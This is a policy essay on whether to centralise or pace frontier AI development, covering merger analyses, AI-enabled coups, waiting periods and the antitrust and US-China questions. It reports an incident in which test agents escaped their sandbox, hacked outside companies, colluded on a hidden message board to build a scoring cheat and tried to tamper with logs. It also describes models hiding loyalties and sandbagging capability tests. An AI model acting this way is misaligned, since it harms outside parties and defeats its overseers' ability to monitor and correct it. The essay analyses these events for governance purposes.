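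CERN is an attractive model because its members pooled their money to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. However, its discoveries have little military use, so rival states can share them. Belfield thinks a frontier AI laboratory run jointly by the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage. If only friendly countries took part, they would still have to agree on voting rules. If every member had a veto, any one of them could block a decision, and under majority voting the others could overrule the country that paid the most.

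Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. An allied project ranks first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. A national project ranks first on security, and private development ranks first on feasibility because it already exists. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and several depend on allies restraining the US government. If allies could only object, an allied project might behave much like a national one.

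### How much is AI like the atomic bomb?

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could claim scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else. As Belfield recounts, part of the project's money went through an account that the government hid from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice-president. Britain and Canada supplied research and scientists, but had no say in decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. The secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, whose spies included the physicist Klaus Fuchs, than against the public and the allies.

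An AI project on that scale would be harder to hide. Belfield expects the largest computing cluster of 2030 to need about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. A government could still conceal what its models can do, which is what other countries would most want to know.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, a single AI project would also have no definite endpoint. Everyone involved in the Manhattan Project knew they had reached their goal when the first bomb exploded in July 1945. But each AI model helps to build the next, so the people in charge could always argue that it was too early to give up their special powers.

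The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Belfield expects AI clusters to cost hundreds of billions. Taxpayers had to fund the bomb because it had no private customers, but investors are already paying for AI. If the government excluded those investors, it would take on the cost and might bring down the stock market, since technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value.

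Civilian use is perhaps the largest difference between AI today and atomic energy in the 1940s. Nobody depended on atomic energy in 1942, and there was still no civilian industry to take over in 1946, when the United States offered to place it under international control in the Baruch Plan. Businesses, schools and hospitals already use frontier AI models every day. A national project would have to either cut them off or keep selling to them, which would require it to do much of what the companies do now.

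### Would a merger slow the race?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined how a merger would affect racing, concentration of power and the security of models. They found it very unclear whether centralising would do good or harm, but guessed that it would probably do harm.

A merger should reduce racing between American companies, though teams inside one organisation can still compete. How much it would help depends on how harmful the rivalry would be without it. Hadshar and Davidson expected regulation to curb the worst effects of rivalry, and competition on safety to offset some of the rest. Competition on safety looks less likely to help now that companies have made their promises to pause depend on what their rivals do.

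A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining the companies' computing power might speed up American development, and a longer lead would give the project more time to stop and check for danger later. But China might respond by merging its own developers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 30 months away, a lead of six months. If a merger makes American development a quarter faster, the United States needs about 19 months and the lead grows to about 11. If China then speeds up by a quarter too, it needs 24 months, and the American lead shrinks to just under five months, less than before the merger. If bureaucracy cancels out the American gain and China still speeds up, both countries need 24 months and the lead disappears.

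Forethought lists other ways a merger could backfire. China might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had set up the project to beat China, pausing it might be politically hard, however far ahead it was.

Readers of the analysis disagreed about whether centralising would speed up AI development. One pointed to nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until funding went to a single approach and progress slowed drastically. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, and that the difficulty of the problem probably caused the centralisation. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the question, because it started a large effort where almost none existed, whereas an AI merger would combine several existing ones.

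Another reader objected to comparing one project with several on the same date. If merging makes progress faster, the single project will have more dangerous models on that date. It seems fairer to compare the two at the same level of capability. The single project would reach that level earlier, leaving outsiders less time to prepare.

### Would the models be harder to steal?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could call on the government's best experts, but it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose each of four companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. A merged project would therefore be less likely to lose a model even if more determined attacks raised its risk to 25 per cent. However, a thief who broke into it would get the best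 model, while one who broke into the least secure of the four companies might get only the fourth-best.

Forethought suggests that the security benefit of a merger would depend on who was trying to steal the models. Stronger security would keep out most criminals and smaller states, but China has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a single national project. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

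The government could also protect several companies without merging them. Under the strictest security Belfield describes, staff might work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and answer questions about their finances, drug use and sex lives. No company is likely to impose this alone, because its staff could leave for a more relaxed rival, and American law limits its freedom to turn away foreigners. A government rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove both obstacles. But the government would still have several organisations to protect, and some readers doubted that the weakest would ever be as secure as a single project.

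### Why Forethought leans against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct and no competitor forcing it to sell its best models. It would also probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could. Its designers could add safeguards, such as limiting its lobbying or letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a project with enormous power might ignore them.

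Some people don't accept that centralising AI development is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AI is more than double the cost of building it, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. A government worried about national security can use contracts and regulation instead of centralising. And if one company's AI begins to improve itself, the government could require the company to sell its rivals any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, which would limit how far it could pull ahead.

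The answer depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent and says that a higher estimate could reverse its conclusion. One reader argued that it matters which humans control an AI only if humans control it at all.

A careful government might run a single project well, but some readers replied that they expected the present administration to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers. The same officials would have to regulate competing companies, so this concern is a reason to distrust both plans. Under a bad regulator, though, companies could still be more careful than the law requires.

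### Fewer projects, fewer chances of disaster?

A more basic objection applies Bostrom's urn of inventions to AI models. If each model is a draw from the urn and one bad draw is enough to ruin everything, we should want as few draws, and so as few projects, as possible.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the risk depends on the number of dangerous models, not the number of organisations. Suppose each new frontier model has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies each build four models, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 causes a catastrophe. A single project that builds four models faces a risk of about 8 per cent, but if it uses the merged computing power to build 20, the risk is again 33 per cent. A merger therefore reduces this danger only if the project trains fewer risky models or makes each one safer.

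The case for a single project also depends on whether one bad AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other systems of similar strength could contain it, having several developers would provide some protection that a single project lacks. If attack is much easier than defence, extra developers would only add to the danger.

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of both arrangements. A central project could do only the most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate companies could continue but would need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. Hadshar and Davidson are interested in both proposals, and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

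### When a leader no longer needs people

The fear of concentrated power is more specific than a general dislike of monopoly. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

1. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them and officials have to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can bring a ruler down.
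2. AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development could replace many of those people.
3. Its developers can train it to obey a particular person, and it need not have a conscience, a family in the crowd or a fear of prosecution.
4. Whoever controls such AI could therefore take power without having to persuade many people to help.

The second step is the weakest. Software can't patrol a city, so a plotter would still need soldiers until there were enough robots and drones to replace them. But the plotter might need far fewer people than before and could use AI to work out which of them would obey.

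AI could end up serving a plotter in three ways. A head of state could openly order that military AI obey them above the law. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps build. Or a few officials or executives could keep the strongest models to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A single project would rule out independent providers, because even if ten companies adapted its model for the army, a loyalty hidden in the original could survive in all ten versions.

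Competing companies protect against some of this. Rivals have the skill to find a hidden loyalty and a commercial reason to reveal it, and a plotter can't monopolise the best AI while others have something nearly as good. The second protection could be temporary, because recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. The head of the leading company would then be the main concern. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration between AI projects and concentration within the leading ones as separate risks.

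Competition offers the least protection against AI that openly obeys a head of state. An army could buy models from three suppliers and instruct all three to obey the president without question. Only a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders, with people outside the chain of command checking compliance, would address this. The rule is needed whether there is one developer or ten, and it would be easier to establish while the army is still made up mainly of people who can refuse to break it.

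People who worry mainly about misalignment have their own reason to care about coups. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone attempting a coup this way would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could no longer use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup might end with the AI in charge.

### Direction without a merger

The US government already directs parts of AI development without owning the companies. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The mission aims to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists six priorities, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors,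 and describes a planned platform that will use the supercomputers in the department's national laboratories.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia offered $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also taking part.

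These companies keep their own models and go on competing. Genesis therefore influences what people use AI for, but has little effect on who builds frontier models or how fast. It has few of the dangers or benefits of a merger. It may still take money from other scientific research. When Zhang asked the mission's leader, Darío Gil, about reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis, Gil disputed them.

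A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 concerned much more direct control. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

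Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

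The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had objected to one the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of new weaknesses, since defenders need time to respond, but distinguishes this from slowing research. People trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

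The companies' experience supports her. If two of them found weaknesses separately within months, others will probably find some too. A pause of even six months would still help if banks and governments used it to replace vulnerable systems, but it would also leave defenders less sure which systems to replace first. Continuing the research while restricting the results, as the companies say they are doing, seems better than stopping if they can keep thieves out.

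How the government exercises its influence may matter more than this one request. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei approves of the cooperation but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". It makes sense to keep the details of a broken code secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules officials use to block a model's release. Without knowing those rules, neither Congress nor the public can tell a sound decision from a political favour.

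Separate companies do make this kind of control easier to contest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's objection in their public statement. Employees of a secret government project would have found that much harder to do.

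## Can companies and their government slow AI development together?

The government could set public limits for every frontier company instead of making private requests. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it doesn't fall behind if they have to slow down too. In 2026 this idea went from an employees' petition to draft laws in about four months.

### From a petition to a plan

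In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed this on 21 July, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

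Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

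A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked for US support in developing the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter but said it expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", according to the statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

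In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella as supporters and says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, says that governments were more divided than developers.

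### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check how it trains its models, verify that it keeps its promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

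Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. In October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Lifland quotes the first four at length, and Parekh summarises all five.

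1. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations must test frontier models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. An expert agency can lengthen the wait.
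5. Above certain levels of capability, a company can't train or use a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle differs from the secret vetting VandeHei described because Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts it can avoid contested judgements, since nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risks. He still thinks officials would do better than companies judging their own products.

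### How a waiting period would slow the loop

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If each new model immediately helps build the next, models can eventually arrive faster than people can check them. A waiting period slows this cycle by forcing researchers to keep using an older model for a while.

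As an invented example, suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at human speed. The best existing model lets researchers work twice as fast, and each new one doubles their speed again. During a wait, researchers use the newest model whose own wait is over. The table shows how many months after the start each model is ready.

| Model | No wait | Half-month wait | Two-month wait | Nine-month wait |
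|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10 | 12 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 14 | 19.5 |

If researchers wait two months after finishing the first model before using it, they work on the second at twice human speed during the wait and complete 4 of the 12 months' work. Using the first model then lets them work at four times human speed, so they finish the other 8 months' work in two months.

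The delay grows as progress accelerates, when people most need time to check the models. Without a wait, the fourth model arrives about three weeks after the third. A two-month wait widens that gap to about six weeks and a nine-month wait widens it to three months, though the loop continues in every column.

More detailed models also predict a modest delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. A wait of the length he proposed would provide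 only a fraction of that unless the agency extended it or other limits added further delay.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Because the company's research continues in the meantime, Lifland calculates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although that may be a slight underestimate. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

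How much a wait achieves also depends on how much AI is speeding up the research. METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

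(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If a wait left researchers with half as much effective labour, including work done by AI, progress would fall to 0.5^0.55, or 68 per cent, of its former pace. The main alternative is a cap on computing power for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a cap that cuts the share of a company's computing power devoted to improving its models from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. By Tadepalli's formula, that would slow progress to (20/66)^0.45, or 58 per cent, of its former pace, even if the amount of labour stayed the same. Progress would probably slow further, because AI researchers need computing power too.

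A cap on AI R&D compute slows research as soon as it starts, while a deployment lag has more effect later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two if politics allowed it.

### Ways around the wait

A company that wanted to evade a waiting period could try several methods.

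- **Small steps.** If the rule covered only models at least 10 per cent better than the last one, a company could train ten in a row that were each 9 per cent better. The tenth would be 2.4 times as good as the original, and none would have had to wait.
- **An early clock.** It could register an unfinished model, keep training it during the wait, and then use the much stronger result at once.
- **Poor test results.** It could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, so that the model seemed too weak for the rule to apply.
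- **False labels.** Anthropic's own wait allows a new model to help with safety and security work, and the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable.
- **Outside help.** Another firm could use the new model to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses the first two. The proposal compares each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements add up. The developer must also give an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. If training changes the weights, the code changes too, and the new version needs its own wait. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a repaired model could stop a harmful one.

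AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests answers to the others. Auditors could give a model extra training on AI research to reveal abilities it had hidden, and companies could promise not to buy AI-generated data. Companies could also be required to publish most of the results and code from work they label as safety research. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would pay for that research and share the benefits with its competitors.

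All of this depends on knowing what a company's computers are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any such rule by running forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and have outside auditors check it. They think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. An error of 6 per cent of total computing power would let a company capped at 20 per cent use 26 per cent. Cheating could therefore still be worthwhile, but the company couldn't hide a return to full speed.

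In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a different condition: no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for 90 days. Millions of users would find faults that a few evaluators had missed, and companies couldn't keep their best models to themselves. But this could push a company to release a model before its safeguards against misuse were ready. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models for that reason, so a public trial seems better suited to finding ordinary faults than to testing skills such as hacking.

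### Limiting speed or limiting danger

Lifland would rather cap computing power than rely on Amodei's fifth principle, which ties each advance to improvements in safety. The principle is attractive because it slows a company only when its models are dangerous, whereas a cap slows safe and dangerous work alike.

AI Futures Project thinks regulation by risk is the best system if governments can run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a monthly limit on that chance, perhaps 1 per cent. Companies would then have a reason to choose a slower but safer design, or to stop using a model they caught misbehaving.

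Three companies that each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in 17 months. AI Futures Project uses similar figures as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with a 75 per cent risk at full speed. These are guesses by people who are unusually worried about AI. Other assessors might produce numbers a tenth as large, and that disagreement is a problem for a law that depends on the numbers.

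A limit on computing power is cruder than judging each model's risk, but easier to apply fairly. A hostile official could call one company's model too risky and approve a similar one from a favoured rival, and the bias would be hard to prove. A cap of 20 per cent is the same for everyone, and an auditor can measure how much computing power each company uses.

### What would the extra time be for?

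Amodei says he rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He also wants the public to have time to decide how to use AI.

Some of Anthropic's recent work shows what a company can do in a few weeks. The Straits Times reports that the training delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to safety and security, and over 100 more were following. These changes are useful, but fixing known kinds of security problems is much easier than making sure a system smarter than its makers shares their aims.

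Slower development doesn't by itself produce more safety research. A company could use the time to serve more customers or save its best ideas for later. AI Futures Project therefore suggests eventually requiring companies to devote about 25 per cent of their computing power to published safety research and at least 70 per cent to serving customers, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. It would start the safety requirement at around 5 per cent and raise it only if the work seemed useful.

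In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines where the extra computing power for safety should come from. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51, or from 25 per cent to 14 if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. This suggests that how companies use their computing power could matter more than how much they slow down. But the model assumes that safety research steadily reduces the danger, which many of Amodei's critics dispute.

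Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that care can solve most problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, or if Lifland is right that safety will take many years, a domestic slowdown would not be enough on its own. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States could have about that long before it had to choose between an agreement with China and speeding up again.

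### What Washington has agreed to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Under the accord, a company's safety team applies its internal controls, outside auditors examine the company, and the government's task force sets deadlines for the work. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

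Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the auditors may start work a month before the requirements for passing are settled.

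Neither deadline limits the pace of development. A company that missed one would break a promise to the president, which could hurt a firm that wants government contracts, but it wouldn't break a law requiring it to have a safety team. But if a company falsely told customers that it was keeping its commitments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat this as deception.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

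| Proposal | Who may block a model? | Who inspects? | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government, if the model is dangerous | Evaluators under the new federal system | Only by blocking dangerous models; it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | Evaluators under the new federal system | Only through the need for approval |
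| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government, if the model is dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI draft is closest to Amodei's plan but goes further on liability, making developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against other people. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as preferring the existing rule, under which a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable care.

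Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, at least a year after the period when Amodei feared a swarm could take over the entire internet. A shorter law requiring only a waiting period and embedded evaluators might start sooner, and Congress could add the rest later.

Passing AI regulation may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want legislation but may face resistance from the White House. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals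 outside Anthropic.

### Would the rules mainly help Anthropic?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can benefit from rules that are expensive to follow if those rules keep smaller competitors out of the market.

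Amodei's plan reduces this danger by covering only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the federal law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. But a new competitor would still face the full burden once it approached the frontier, and established companies would have more influence over the details. Congress could limit that influence by letting the regulator set thresholds in public and paying for its own experts.

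Anthropic has a financial interest in the outcome too. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic went ahead with selling shares to the public in November. A joint slowdown could help Anthropic keep a lead, and would let every company spend less on the next model and more on serving paying customers.

The plan has some disadvantages for Anthropic. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the leader waits while its rivals catch up. Anthropic has also delayed its own training at a time when a six-week lead is valuable. A better test of the plan than Amodei's motives is whether its rules would still bind Anthropic if they became inconvenient.

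Karpf's main criticism is that the plan lets the industry regulate itself and that voluntary evaluators would be weak. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose large fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees do may hope for a job there, and matching those salaries would probably make them depend on money from the industry. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

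Anthropic's own waiting period supports Karpf. The company chose 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Amodei can reply that Anthropic would lose its place if it waited much longer while its rivals carried on, and that this is why he wants a law. His November plan answers part of Karpf's September criticism, because it would make evaluators compulsory and give the government power to act on what they find. The plan would be stronger if evaluators had to wait a few years before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

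Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who argues that the agency could do much more with its existing powers. It could start without waiting for Congress, but it usually punishes unfair or deceptive conduct, and would have a harder time justifying an order that every developer wait 60 days.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported this in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

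An agreement to slow down can resemble a cartel because it can raise profits even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose two AI companies each earn $20 billion from customers and spend $12 billion on research. Neither can take customers from the other, because both keep improving. If they agree to spend $6 billion each, each company's profit rises from $8 billion to $14 billion, and customers wait longer for better models. If each also had to spend $6 billion on safety research, its profit would stay at $8 billion and most of the financial motive for the agreement would disappear.

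Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could say they were limiting a dangerous activity rather than protecting their fees, but a judge might still ask why Congress hadn't imposed the limit.

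Pacing also requires the kind of monitoring that helps a cartel survive. Each company has a reason to cheat if the others slow down, so it needs to know what its rivals are doing. If the companies shared their research plans and release dates directly, they could also use that information to avoid competing. An independent auditor could see each company's records and tell the others only whether it had kept to the limit.

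The companies already have some protection. A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done, without any agreement. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would benefit them. The subscribers will need to show that the companies' leaders went beyond supporting a public proposal and agreed among themselves. The risk is greater if one company publicly says it will slow down when its rivals do and the rivals promptly accept, since a court could treat those statements as an offer and its acceptance.

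Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because companies can test their own models and publish their methods now, but in his second step Amodei asks them to coordinate limits on progress, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. A narrow waiver could cover discussion of test results, common safeguards and how long to wait, but not prices, wages or customers. It could also require an official to attend the discussions and expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

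Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies know what the government was unlikely to prosecute, and would be less likely than an exemption to protect a real cartel. But it wouldn't stop customers from suing, and a successful private antitrust claim can bring three times the actual damages. Companies might therefore avoid the most useful agreements even with official encouragement.

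A law ordering every frontier company to wait 60 days would avoid much of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The companies could still compete on price and quality with the models they were free to use, and courts could review the regulator's decisions.

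## Could rival states agree to limits and check them?

A law that made American companies wait would leave Chinese ones free to catch up, so a long slowdown needs an understanding between the two governments. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they had not agreed to any limits.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced an official dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks planned for September as the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

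Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month produced two commitments on AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with an exchange due in November, and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, includes the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence" and states that both leaders agreed to use that name. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention an agreed name.

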